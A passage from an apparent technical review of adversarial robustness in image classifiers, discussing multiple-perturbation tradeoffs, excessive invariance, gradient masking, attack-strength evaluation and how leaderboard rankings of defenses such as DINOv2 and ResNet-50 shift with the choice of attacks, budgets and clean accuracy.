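Even a small warp takes an image outside both the L-infinity and L2 balls. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a vertical edge between black and white that runs its full height. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 96 values (32 pixels, three colours each) from one extreme to the other. Each value changes by 32 times the L-infinity budget, and the total change has an L2 length of 9.8, about 20 times the L2 budget. To stay inside the balls, the edge could move by only about a thirtieth of a pixel for L-infinity, or a twentieth for L2. Softer edges can move further, but a person wouldn't notice even a whole-pixel shift.

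The model may still correctly classify an image outside the ball if it relies on features that the new attack can't alter.

### Two attacks that no classifier can resist together

Such features don't always exist. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a simple classification task in which resisting one attack means giving in to another. They call such a pair of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of features:

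- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with a high probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- Many weak features, x₁ to x_d, each follow a bell curve with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

For example, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, the sign of any one feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time, but the sign of their sum matches it 97.7% of the time. A classifier can therefore do well by using the strong feature or by adding up the weak ones.

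Each choice is open to a different attack. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.04, can shift every weak feature enough that together they indicate the wrong label, but can hardly affect x₀. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ completely. Spending the same budget on the weak features would change their sum by only 2, compared with its average size of 200.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier, however complex, can average more than 50% accuracy over these two attacks, which is what guessing achieves. The proof compares two attacked inputs. If the true label is +1 and the L-infinity attacker flips the weak features, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. If the true label is −1 and the L1 attacker flips the strong feature, the result looks exactly the same. The two cases have identical distributions but opposite labels, so every gain on one is a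 loss on the other. Written out, with p₊₋ for the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature points to + and the weak ones to −, and p₋₊ for the reverse case:

accuracy under the L-infinity attack = ½ (1 + p₊₋ − p₋₊)

accuracy under the L1 attack = ½ (1 + p₋₊ − p₊₋)

These add up to 1. The two attacks are specific examples within their budgets, and a worst-case attacker can only do better.

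The same argument doesn't establish a trade-off between L-infinity and L2 robustness. Flipping all the weak features takes an L2 length of 2α and flipping the strong one takes 2, however many features there are. An L2 attacker with a budget below both lengths can't fully flip either kind of feature. This may be one reason L2 training often holds up better than L-infinity training on mixed attack suites, but nobody has shown that for images.

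A second theorem covers rotations and translations. The features sit on a grid, and the attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions. A classifier that relies on x₀ can no longer find it among the weak features, and one that ignores all N positions has only weak features left, which the L-infinity attacker can flip. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average error is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N). The proof is harder because a rotation can only hide the strong feature, not reverse it. The attacker therefore makes two moves, first to an input where all features look weak and then to one where the strong feature seems to point the other way. Shifts of up to 3 pixels give N = 49, for which 1/√N is 1/7, so the guarantee at realistic sizes is weaker than the limit of 1/2.

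Both theorems are about this artificial distribution. Tramèr and Boneh say that it is much simpler than real data and doesn't show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics that share some of the distribution's properties.

### What the conflict costs in real networks

Tramèr and Boneh tested for the conflict in images by training CIFAR-10 models against one attack or two. In joint training, the model learned from whichever attack's version of the image gave the higher loss. The L-infinity budget was 4/255 and the L1 budget was 2000/255. They evaluated the models on 1,000 test images.

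| Training | L-infinity attack | L1 attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If the two goals didn't conflict, one model could reach 66.2% in the last column, the lower of the two specialists' scores. The joint model falls 5.1 points short of that. If the attacks were mutually exclusive, as in the theorem, the joint model would have done no better than guessing.

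Rotations and translations gave a similar result. L-infinity training left accuracy under these transformations at about 9%, compared with 5.9% for an undefended model. Training against rotations and translations raised it to about 83% but left no accuracy under the L-infinity attack. The joint model scored 65.7% when the attacker could use either, so compared with L-infinity training alone, it lost at most 5.3 points of L-infinity accuracy and gained at least 56 points against rotations and translations. Ordinary L-infinity models are vulnerable to these transformations mainly because they were not trained against them, and much less because the two kinds of robustness are incompatible.

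Later work supports the view that robustness to one kind of perturbation partly conflicts with robustness to others. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that even its best joint method did worse than specialised models in all but one setting. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned models against one attack after another, for three epochs each, and recorded how every other accuracy changed. Training against norm attacks improved robustness to most non-norm attacks, but training against most non-norm attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm attacks. Because three epochs is short, these results mostly describe interference early in training.

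A model that is robust to each of two attacks may still be vulnerable to a mix of them. Tramèr and Boneh split the attack budget between a small rotation and weaker L-infinity noise, which lowered the jointly trained model's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L1 and L-infinity noise lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points. They prove that for linear classifiers, a mix of two norm attacks is no stronger than the better one alone, but adding a rotation can make the attack stronger. The results for neural networks are consistent with this, although the proof doesn't cover them.

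The conflict was larger on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where joint training against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks reached 52.4%, while the weakest specialist reached 71.8%. The L-infinity specialist shows how a defense can fit a single norm. It scored 91.1% on its own attack, which could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, but 12.1% under L1 and 11.3% under L2. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, and the model's first layer had learned filters that respond only when a pixel rises above about 0.3 or 0.7. An L-infinity attacker can't push a black pixel past the first threshold, but an L2 attacker can easily do so by concentrating the change on a few pixels.

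### Models that ignore too much

A threshold like this can also hide changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. It is very robust to L-infinity noise, but an attacker can alter a picture of a one so that people see a four while the black-and-white version stays the same. In the extreme case, a useless classifier that always gives the same answer resists every perturbation.

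An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer while the true class stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues study the opposite failure, in which the true class changes and the answer doesn't. They call the cause excessive invariance.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trace the remaining vulnerability to the distance that defines the perturbation budget. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters an image's true class. If some larger change leaves the class the same, as is usual with pixel norms, no budget handles both changes correctly. A model trained with a budget below ε* may still fail on the larger change, while one trained with a budget above ε* learns to ignore the smaller change that alters the class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without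 this defect is as hard as the classification task itself, because such a distance would let one label any image correctly by its nearest labelled neighbour.

They tested the argument on MNIST by altering test digits, within a norm budget, to look more like similar digits of another class. Forty people then labelled the results. With an L-infinity budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 digits altered automatically and 44 of the 50 that one of the researchers edited by hand.

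One defense had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy within that budget. On the 100 automatically generated examples, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited examples, its answers matched the human labels 12% of the time. The guarantee is mathematically valid, but it assumes that the true label never changes within the budget.

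The comparison with undefended models is less reliable. With a budget of 0.3, the attack changed the human label on only 21 of 100 digit images. An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of those 21, and the L-infinity-trained network agreed on none. In a related test that limited the number of changed pixels, the 2020 paper's undefended network scored 80%, well above every defense. The 2019 paper's undefended network had scored 54%, slightly below two of the defenses.

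Models can learn to ignore so much without losing test accuracy because the test set seldom contains images that would reveal what they ignore. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, even under noise of 0.4, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

This argument applies only loosely to the leaderboards. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 to 32/255 can alter what people see in a CIFAR-10 image, but RobustBench uses 8/255. They think natural images have the same tradeoff and that current models aren't robust enough for it to show. Also, a warping attack leaves the true class unchanged, so a model that fails on it is too sensitive, not too invariant. Discarding features to resist one attack could still leave a model more dependent on features that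 another attack can alter. This conjecture would fit the fall in mUAR that Kang and colleagues found at training budgets of 16 and 32.

### A bound on the loss under an unseen attack

Dai and colleagues looked for a guarantee that applies to any data. They split a model into a feature extractor h and a final classifier, and define the variation of h over a threat model T as the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images:

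V(h, T) = E [ max over x′, x″ in T of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖ ]

Let S be the seen threat model and T a larger one that contains it, such as S together with a warping attack. They prove that

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the model's output and σ how fast the output can change with the features. The proof is short. The worst image in T and the worst image in S both belong to T, so their features differ by at most the variation, and ρ and σ convert that distance into a difference in loss.

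A developer who doesn't know T can't compute V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an expansion function, which gives an upper limit on the variation over T based on the variation over S. If there is, penalizing variation over S also lowers the limit for T. Variation regularization is based on this reasoning, and in practice it raises accuracy under StAdv considerably. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists between norm balls for linear feature extractors that don't stretch some directions too much more than others. For neural networks, they could only plot the variation of a few hundred trained models and draw a line above the points.

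To see how tight the result is, they used those lines to predict the loss of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity attacks of size 8/255. Its loss under the attack used in training was 0.93 without the penalty and 1.26 with it.

| Unseen attack | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Predicted, with penalty | Measured, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
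| StAdv | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| L2, 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |

A model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30, so every predicted loss in the table is worse than guessing. The predictions also put the attacks in the wrong order. They rank the doubled L-infinity budget as the most damaging, but StAdv did more damage. For L2-trained models facing twice their budget, the predicted loss was lower than the measured loss (1.16 against 1.51 with the penalty), which is impossible for a true upper bound. The theorem holds, but predictions from the fitted lines aren't guaranteed to be upper bounds. Dai and colleagues warn that the bounds can be loose and may predict loss on unseen attacks poorly.

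A tighter version of the bound replaces the variation with a distance between the two threat models in the model's feature space, which comes closer to explaining why some attacks do more damage than others. This distance is the largest gap between any image in T and its nearest image in S. An unseen attack can raise the loss further only if it moves the features somewhere the seen attack couldn't reach. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) gives a related bound on the difference in loss between two attacks, based on how far each can move the model's class scores. Both results suggest that pixel distance is the wrong measure of how unfamiliar an attack is to a model.

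### Why colour changes differ from warps

A colour shift can also move an image far outside the norm balls, but L-infinity models usually withstand the ReColor attack. Dai and colleagues tested this by letting the attacker choose between the seen attack and one other. All of these models are ResNet-18s without the penalty.

| Data and training | Seen attack | Seen or ReColor | Seen or StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
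| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 47.5% | 47.5% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 66.7% | 66.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 22.7% | 22.7% | 4.0% |
| ImageNette, L-infinity | 49.6% | 49.6% | 34.3% |
| ImageNette, L2 | 85.0% | 72.2% | 1.3% |

ReColor breaks almost no image that the seen attack hadn't already broken, except on the ImageNette L2 model, whose training budget was very small for images of that size. StAdv does far more damage, though the ImageNette L-infinity model keeps over two-thirds of its accuracy. These measurements match the fits by Li and colleagues, in which accuracy under the seen attack predicted accuracy under ReColor well but accuracy under StAdv hardly at all.

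A theory from 2026 accounts for part of this. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, consider changes so small that the loss responds to them in a straight line. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, they show that

loss under a norm attack ≈ ordinary loss + ε × E[size of g]

loss under a colour attack ≈ ordinary loss + η × E[size of g along colour directions]

where ε and η are the two budgets. The gradient along colour directions can't be larger than the whole gradient, so training that shrinks the whole also limits the colour part. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model can ignore colour and remain sensitive to everything else.

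Xie and colleagues also show that making a classifier ignore colour can make it more sensitive to norm attacks. A classifier needs some gradient along the direction that separates the classes. Suppose a toy image has two values, the first of which represents colour, and the classes are separated along (3, 4). The shortest gradient with a given effect C along that direction has length C/5. If the gradient must have no colour component, the shortest has length C/4, which makes the model 25% more sensitive. The result requires the class direction to partly overlap with colour. It covers only norms strictly between L1 and L-infinity, so it doesn't formally apply to L-infinity attacks, the most common threat model.

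The first pair of formulas would also hold for tiny warps, so it can't explain why StAdv is so much worse than ReColor. A likely reason is that ReColor applies one mapping of colours to the whole image, while StAdv can move each pixel separately and so has many more ways to find a mistake. The size of the change also matters, and the transfer disappears under a stronger colour attack. Xie and colleagues tested defenses on CIFAR-100 against ACE, an attack that makes large, smooth colour changes. RAMP, a defense built for several norms at once, matched plain L-infinity training under an L-infinity attack, at 25.5%, but scored 2.9% under ACE. Meta noise generation scored 4.7% under the L-infinity attack and 30.3% under ACE.

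Xie and colleagues suggest that the conflict comes from the scale of the changes. Norm attacks mostly alter fine detail, while ACE shifts colour over large areas. When perturbations were plotted by similarity, five types of attack formed separate clusters in terms of spatial frequency but were largely mixed in terms of pixels. Their defense uses this separation to predict the type of attack and apply filters trained for it. It reached 37.4% under ACE but only 13.6% under the L-infinity attack, about half of what plain L-infinity training achieves.

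## When is a reversal produced by the evaluation rather than by the defense?

An attack gives only an upper bound on a defense's accuracy, which can be tight for one defense and loose for another. Suppose defense B overtakes defense A when evaluators add a new attack. A better version of that attack might lower either score, but only a lower score for B would undo the reversal, so B's score is the one to check first. The choice of budget and differences in clean accuracy can also reorder defenses, even when every attack works as intended.

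### DINOv2 under a stronger attack

DINOv2, which was not adversarially trained, has the highest UA2 of the ten ImageNet models compared earlier. Kaufmann and colleagues first tested it under L-infinity with 50 steps of ordinary PGD. They then switched to APGD-CE, one of AutoAttack's self-adjusting versions of PGD, and later added APGD-T, which targets particular wrong classes. They ran the same attacks on a ResNet-50 with L-infinity adversarial training.

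| Attack | ResNet-50, 2/255 | ResNet-50, 4/255 | ResNet-50, 8/255 | DINOv2, 2/255 | DINOv2, 4/255 | DINOv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.8% | 38.9% | 23.9% | 16.7% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| APGD-CE | 46.2% | 37.9% | 22.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| APGD-CE and APGD-T | 43.6% | 33.8% | 18.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 4/255, the stronger attacks cost the ResNet-50 5.1 points and DINOv2 everything it had.

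In the PGD row, quadrupling the budget halves the ResNet-50's accuracy but lowers DINOv2's by only 2.3 points, which is a warning sign. Accuracy should fall towards zero as the budget grows, because a large enough budget lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square. If accuracy levels off well before that, the attack is probably stuck.

On ImageNet-100, the weak attack produced an actual reversal. Under PGD at 2/255, the ResNet-50 led DINOv2 by 64.5% to 42.3%, but at 8/255 DINOv2 led by 37.7% to 15.7%. With the targeted attack added at 8/255, the ResNet-50 scored 13.6% and DINOv2 0.0%, so DINOv2's lead came entirely from the weak attack's failure.

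Kaufmann and colleagues reran only the L-infinity attack in this way. The eight attacks behind UA2 search their hidden settings with the same plain PGD, using 80 to 100 steps, and may get stuck too. DINOv2 leads the ViT-base with L-infinity training by only 27.7% to 25.8% in UA2. Its 14.3% under JPEG looks the most doubtful, because the other models without adversarial training all scored 0.2% or less there. If a better JPEG attack reduced it to zero, DINOv2's UA2 would be 25.9%, about level with the ViT-base. A better optimizer would presumably lower the ViT-base's score too, though probably by less.

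Repeating the same attack can't show whether the evaluation or the defense produced a reversal. When Kaufmann and colleagues changed the random starting points for two ResNet-50 models, UA2 had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points, but an attack that gets stuck may well give results that are just as consistent.

### Gradient masking

This problem is usually called gradient masking. The model's gradients give an attacker little useful direction, even though adversarial examples exist within the budget, so PGD stalls.

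High confidence alone can cause this. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For the usual loss, cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logit of class k is

p_k − 1 if k is the correct class, and p_k otherwise

where p_k is the probability the model gives to class k. Take a model with two classes whose logits differ by 10. The wrong class has a probability of about 0.00005, which leaves a small but usable gradient. If someone multiplies both logits by 20, the wrong class's probability drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has nothing to follow. But the larger logit is still the larger one, so every prediction is the same as before and the model is exactly as easy to fool.

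An evaluator can check for this with little extra computation by multiplying or dividing all logits by a constant and rerunning the attack. Any change in accuracy must come from the attack. Another remedy is to use a loss based on differences between logits, like the one included in AutoAttack, because it doesn't fade as confidence rises.

Vanishing gradients probably don't fully explain DINOv2's fall. Most of it came from APGD-CE, which uses cross-entropy like plain PGD but adapts its step size. Plain PGD took fixed steps of about 1/255, a quarter of the 4/255 budget, which may have been too coarse for this model.

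Gradient masking makes a defense appear to rise in the ranking when the old attack works despite the masking and the new one doesn't. AutoAttack combines several attacks, so it often gives a defense with masked gradients a realistic score on an L-infinity leaderboard. If the new warping or snow attack uses only plain PGD, the same defense gets an inflated score and moves up the ranking.

Adversarial examples made on a different model offer another check, since an attacker with full access to the defended model should do at least as well as one using these examples. On RobustBench, they showed that the neural differential equation model's robustness score was too high. Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit such evaluations, especially where AutoAttack flags a score as possibly too high, but the resulting corrections cover only the leaderboard's own threat models.

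### Measuring the quality of an attack

Recent work tries to measure how close an attack comes to the worst case. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks with a fixed limit on model queries. For each image, AttackBench keeps the smallest successful change that any attack found. These changes give a curve of the lowest known accuracy at every perturbation budget. An attack scores well if its curve lies close to this one.

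Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the score as

optimality = (B − area under the attack's curve) / (B − area under the lowest known curve)

where B is clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the lowest known curve reaches zero. For example, with a clean accuracy of 80% and a budget of 10, B is 8. If the attack's curve has an area of 4 and the lowest known curve an area of 3, the attack's optimality is 4/5, or 80%.

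On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Two teams that both report results "under APGD" could therefore rank the same defenses differently.

Attacks stronger than AutoAttack can lower measured accuracy further, but in ordinary cases this hardly changes the ranking. Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks into a larger test and ran it on 30 defenses, using 1,000 images for each. All ten ImageNet defenses tested under L2 had lower accuracy than under AutoAttack, by up to 4.8 points (15.5% instead of 20.3%). Only two of them changed places, and they were 0.2 points apart under AutoAttack. All ten had ordinary L-infinity training, so the drop was nearly uniform.

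The optimality score can mislead because it compares attacks only with each other. If every attack in the pool gets stuck on a defense that masks its gradients, the lowest known curve is too high and all the attacks look nearly optimal. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool, which contains only gradient-based attacks, doesn't faithfully test such defenses. Both projects also give optimality scores only for norm attacks, though the method could extend to warping or snow.

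### Two tests of the same property

A change of protocol can reorder models as much as a new attack type. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the usual robustness test combined ten-step PGD with FGSM, a one-step attack, and divided the result by clean accuracy. Across 326 models, the rank correlation between this test and AutoAttack was the 0.64 mentioned earlier. If that is Spearman's rho, the usual conversion implies that about 27% of model pairs were reversed. This estimate is rough because most models score near zero under AutoAttack, but it equals the share estimated for Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models when PPGD, a perceptual attack, replaces the L-infinity attack.

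Weak optimization probably accounts for part of the reversal. One group of models was trained with A1, a 600-epoch recipe with modern data augmentation and no adversarial training. A2 and A3 are shorter versions of it.

| Training | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A3, 100 epochs | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| A2, 300 epochs | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| A1, 600 epochs | 0.47 | 0.05 |

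*Beyond Accuracy* suggests that these recipes move the class boundaries further from the images. Masked gradients seem a more likely explanation, because more distant boundaries should also have helped against AutoAttack, where the effect of longer training disappears.

The tests also seem to differ in budget. In a separate comparison, adversarially trained models scored 0.52 under FGSM and PGD but 0.68 under AutoAttack. Models can't classify more images correctly under a stronger attack with the same budget, so AutoAttack probably had a smaller budget. The correlation of 0.64 therefore reflects changes in both attack quality and budget.

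*Beyond Accuracy* preferred the weaker test partly because AutoAttack can't separate the many models that score near zero. It's right about AutoAttack, but the weaker test may separate those models mainly by how easily PGD gets stuck on them. Before attributing reversals to a new attack type, evaluators could compare the rankings from two good attacks of the old type at the same budget. The share of model pairs that swap order between those two rankings is a baseline for the share that swap when the new type is added.

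### Random and optimized distortions

An attack called "snow" can mean random snowfall or optimized snowflakes. In the comparison of random and optimized settings described earlier, Kaufmann and colleagues also tested three ResNet-50s trained with data augmentation (DeepAugment, Mixup and AugMix).

| Training | Random settings | Place | Optimized settings | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 1 | 3.0% | 5 |
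| Mixup | 59.9% | 2 | 4.8% | 3 |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3 | 3.5% | 4 |
| Standard | 55.2% | 4 | 1.6% | 6 |
| L2 | 43.2% | 5 | 13.9% | 1 |
| L-infinity | 40.6% | 6 | 10.0% | 2 |

Ten of the 15 pairs reverse, and rho is −0.54. With random settings, the suite behaves like a test of common corruptions. Its ranking of these six agrees closely with that of ImageNet-C, a standard corruption benchmark (rho is 0.89).

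Both columns are useful, since one measures robustness to bad weather and the other robustness to an adversary. But it would be a mistake to compare an optimized L-infinity score with a random snow score and attribute the reversal to snow. Trying many random settings doesn't replace optimization. In another test by Kaufmann and colleagues, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search lowered it to 7.2%. In the 2019 version of their study, Kang and colleagues found that optimized snowflakes were fainter than random ones but did more damage.

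Reporting accuracy under both random and optimized versions of an attack shows how much of the damage depends on optimization. For most attacks in the 2023 suite, much of it does. A Swin transformer with L-infinity training had a clean accuracy of 71.1% on 1,000 images and lost almost nothing to random versions of JPEG, Snow and Pixel, but random Kaleidoscope polygons cut its accuracy to 10.2%. The same polygons cut the accuracy of a small ConvNeXt-V2 without adversarial training from 82.1% to 60.7%, so it was about 50 points ahead of the Swin before any optimization. The lead that large models without adversarial training have on Kaleidoscope may therefore come mostly from tolerating clutter.

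### The size of the distortion

Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 against L2 attacks with a very large budget of 9,600. The model seemed to withstand the Elastic attack when the warps were small, but tests with large warps showed that its robustness to L2 attacks didn't transfer to Elastic. An evaluator who tests only one warp size could report either result, depending on the size.

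This is why their UAR score uses six sizes for each attack. The range starts at the largest size that a model trained against the attack handles almost as well as clean images, and ends where such a model drops below 25% accuracy or people can no longer recognize the images. They repeatedly doubled the size within this range and kept the six sizes whose difficulty best matched the L-infinity attack. For Gabor, they chose six of ten sizes between 6.25 and 3,200.

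Scionis and colleagues ranked defenses with AutoAttack at ten budgets to measure how much the budget matters when the attack type stays the same. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places somewhere in the range, and under L-infinity all ten ImageNet defenses moved by at least two. Some of this movement is unavoidable because a ranking at a budget near zero is just a ranking by clean accuracy. Under L-infinity, they observed only one pair swap beyond the standard budget, so most of that reordering apparently happened at smaller budgets.

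One study ranks defenses by the area under the whole curve of accuracy against budget, which avoids choosing a single budget. It divides that area by the area for an imaginary defense that matches the best real one on every image. Large reversals between norms remain, so an unlucky choice of budget can't explain them. An L-infinity model by Gowal and colleagues ranks first of 20 under L-infinity but 16th under L2, and a ResNet-18 with L2 training ranks first under L2 but 12th under L-infinity.

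### Clean accuracy

An image that a model misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack, so a plain mean of accuracy under attack, such as UA2, favours models with high clean accuracy. Dividing that mean by clean accuracy gives the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack, which can change the ranking.

| Model | Clean accuracy | UA2 | UA2 divided by clean accuracy |
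|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 27.7% | 32% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training | 76.8% | 25.8% | 34% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 19.2% | 22% |
| Swin-base | 85.3% | 15.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 13.9% | 25% |

DINOv2 loses first place even without a stronger attack, and the L2-trained ResNet-50 moves ahead of both ConvNeXt-V2-large and Swin-base.

Dividing by clean accuracy also changes the result for random distortions. The standard ResNet-50 beat its adversarially trained versions by at least 12 points, but it kept 73% of its clean accuracy, compared with 77% for the L2 model and 74% for the L-infinity model. The adversarially trained models trailed because they started about 20 points lower on clean images.

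Someone deploying a model cares about the undivided score, since errors matter to them whatever the cause. The divided score suits a researcher who wants to know what a training method does against an attack, but it can favor less accurate models, which mostly get the easy images right, and these may also be the hardest to attack. Comparing two models only on the images that both classify correctly before the attack would avoid most of this bias.

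### The two defenses that rose in OODRobustBench

HE rose to third place and AS to first in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ranking because of their scores on unseen attacks. Clean accuracy can't explain HE's rise, since HE's is 85.1%, about eight points below that of BDM, the L-infinity leader. AS's clean accuracy is 95.2%, only two points above BDM's, but AS leads BDM by almost 11 points on unseen attacks. For both defenses, the main alternative explanation to real robustness is a weak attack.

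AS is hard to attack properly because it has several parts. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mix the probabilities from an accurate but fragile network with those from a robust one:

output = (1 − α) × fragile network + α × robust network

A third network sets α for each image, ideally high for attacked images and low for clean ones. Its design comes from a detector of adversarial images. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such detectors catch the attack types they were trained on but not necessarily others, so a new type of attack would be expected to evade the third network and reach the fragile one. AS still did well on the unseen attacks, so either the third network generalizes better than expected or the attacks were poorly suited to attacking the combined networks.

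Bai and colleagues tested AS with PGD, AutoAttack and attacks adapted to its design, but considered only norm-bounded attacks. As evidence that AS is robust to other threat models, they cite an outside evaluation that appears to be OODRobustBench itself. A warping attack adapted to AS would try to lower α and fool the fragile network at the same time.

HE fixes the lengths of the final features and weights, so its logits can vary only within a set range. LPA's penalty settings may work for ordinary logits but not for HE's. Rescaling the logits and rerunning LPA would be an easy way to test this conjecture.

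No published work seems to have re-tested either model with warping or perceptual attacks adapted to it. Scionis and colleagues tested a defense whose first author, like HE's, is named Pang, but it is a different model, with 62.5% under L-infinity, and they used only norm attacks.

HE's rise is more fragile than AS's. HE would lose third place if stronger attacks lowered its scores by a total of just over four points across the six unseen attacks, assuming the other models' scores stayed the same. AS would have to lose more than 58 points in total before BDM regained first place.

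## How much does the new ranking depend on which attacks are added?

Evaluators who add unseen attacks to a test have to pick them, and in a suite of eight attacks a single pick can decide which model comes first. Kaufmann and colleagues print the accuracy of ten ImageNet models on each attack behind UA2, so anyone can recompute the ranking for a different selection. These are the eight best models, with accuracies in percent:

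| Attack | DINOv2 | ViT-base, L-infinity | ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity | ConvNeXt-V2-large | ConvNeXt-V2-huge | Swin-base | ResNet-50, L2 | ResNet-50, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 14.3 | 52.6 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.7 | 6.9 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 26.3 | 23.8 | 39.1 | 42.5 | 31.4 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 34.4 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 13.8 | 12.9 | 21.4 | 23.8 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
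| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 16.1 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 27.1 | 30.2 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

### Dropping one attack at a time

The next table gives the mean accuracy of five of these models over all eight attacks, and over the other seven when one is dropped.

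| Attack dropped | DINOv2 | ViT-base | ConvNeXt-base | ResNet-50, L2 | ResNet-50, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 25.8 | 22.3 | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| JPEG | 29.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| Elastic | 25.6 | 25.7 | 22.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| Wood | 26.0 | 22.8 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 8.0 |
| Glitch | 29.2 | 27.5 | 23.7 | 14.1 | 9.3 |
| Kaleidoscope | 25.1 | 28.3 | 25.2 | 15.8 | 11.3 |
| Pixel | 29.2 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 14.5 | 10.6 |
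| Snow | 29.7 | 25.6 | 21.2 | 13.7 | 9.2 |
| Gabor | 27.4 | 26.7 | 23.7 | 15.5 | 11.2 |

DINOv2 leads in six of the eight reduced suites. Without Kaleidoscope, the ViT-base leads by 3.2 points and DINOv2 is third, nearly tied with the ConvNeXt-base. Without Elastic, the ViT-base leads DINOv2 by 0.1 points.

Such cases are quick to find by comparing a model's total lead with its margin on each attack. A model that leads by m points on average over k attacks leads by k × m points in total, and it loses the lead if an attack on which its margin is larger than that total is dropped. DINOv2 leads the ViT-base by 15.3 points in total, so it would fall behind without Kaleidoscope, where its margin is 38.1 points, or without Elastic, where its margin is 16.3. Its margin on every other attack is below 15.3. A ninth attack would put the ViT-base first if the ViT-base led on it by more than 15.3 points,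 and it leads by 38.3 on JPEG.

The ranking as a whole changes much less than its top places. Across all ten models, dropping one attack reverses at most three of the 45 pairs, or 7%. Dropping Glitch or Pixel reverses none, probably because the eight models differ by only about 12 points on each of those attacks. They differ by more than 45 points on JPEG and Kaleidoscope, so these two attacks influence a plain mean far more, even though all eight attacks nominally have equal weight.

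In some suites, the top model stays first whichever single attack is removed. The 2019 version of the ImageNet study gives scores on its six attacks for eight models without adversarial training. The best, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix (random mixtures of image augmentations), has an mUAR of 23.2, and the runner-up has 19.0. The AugMix model scores highest on five of the six attacks. On the sixth, JPEG, all eight models score 1.8 or 1.9. Removing any one attack leaves the top four in the same order, but removing the L1 attack moves SqueezeNet, a very small network, from seventh to fifth.

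### The L2 advantage depends on JPEG

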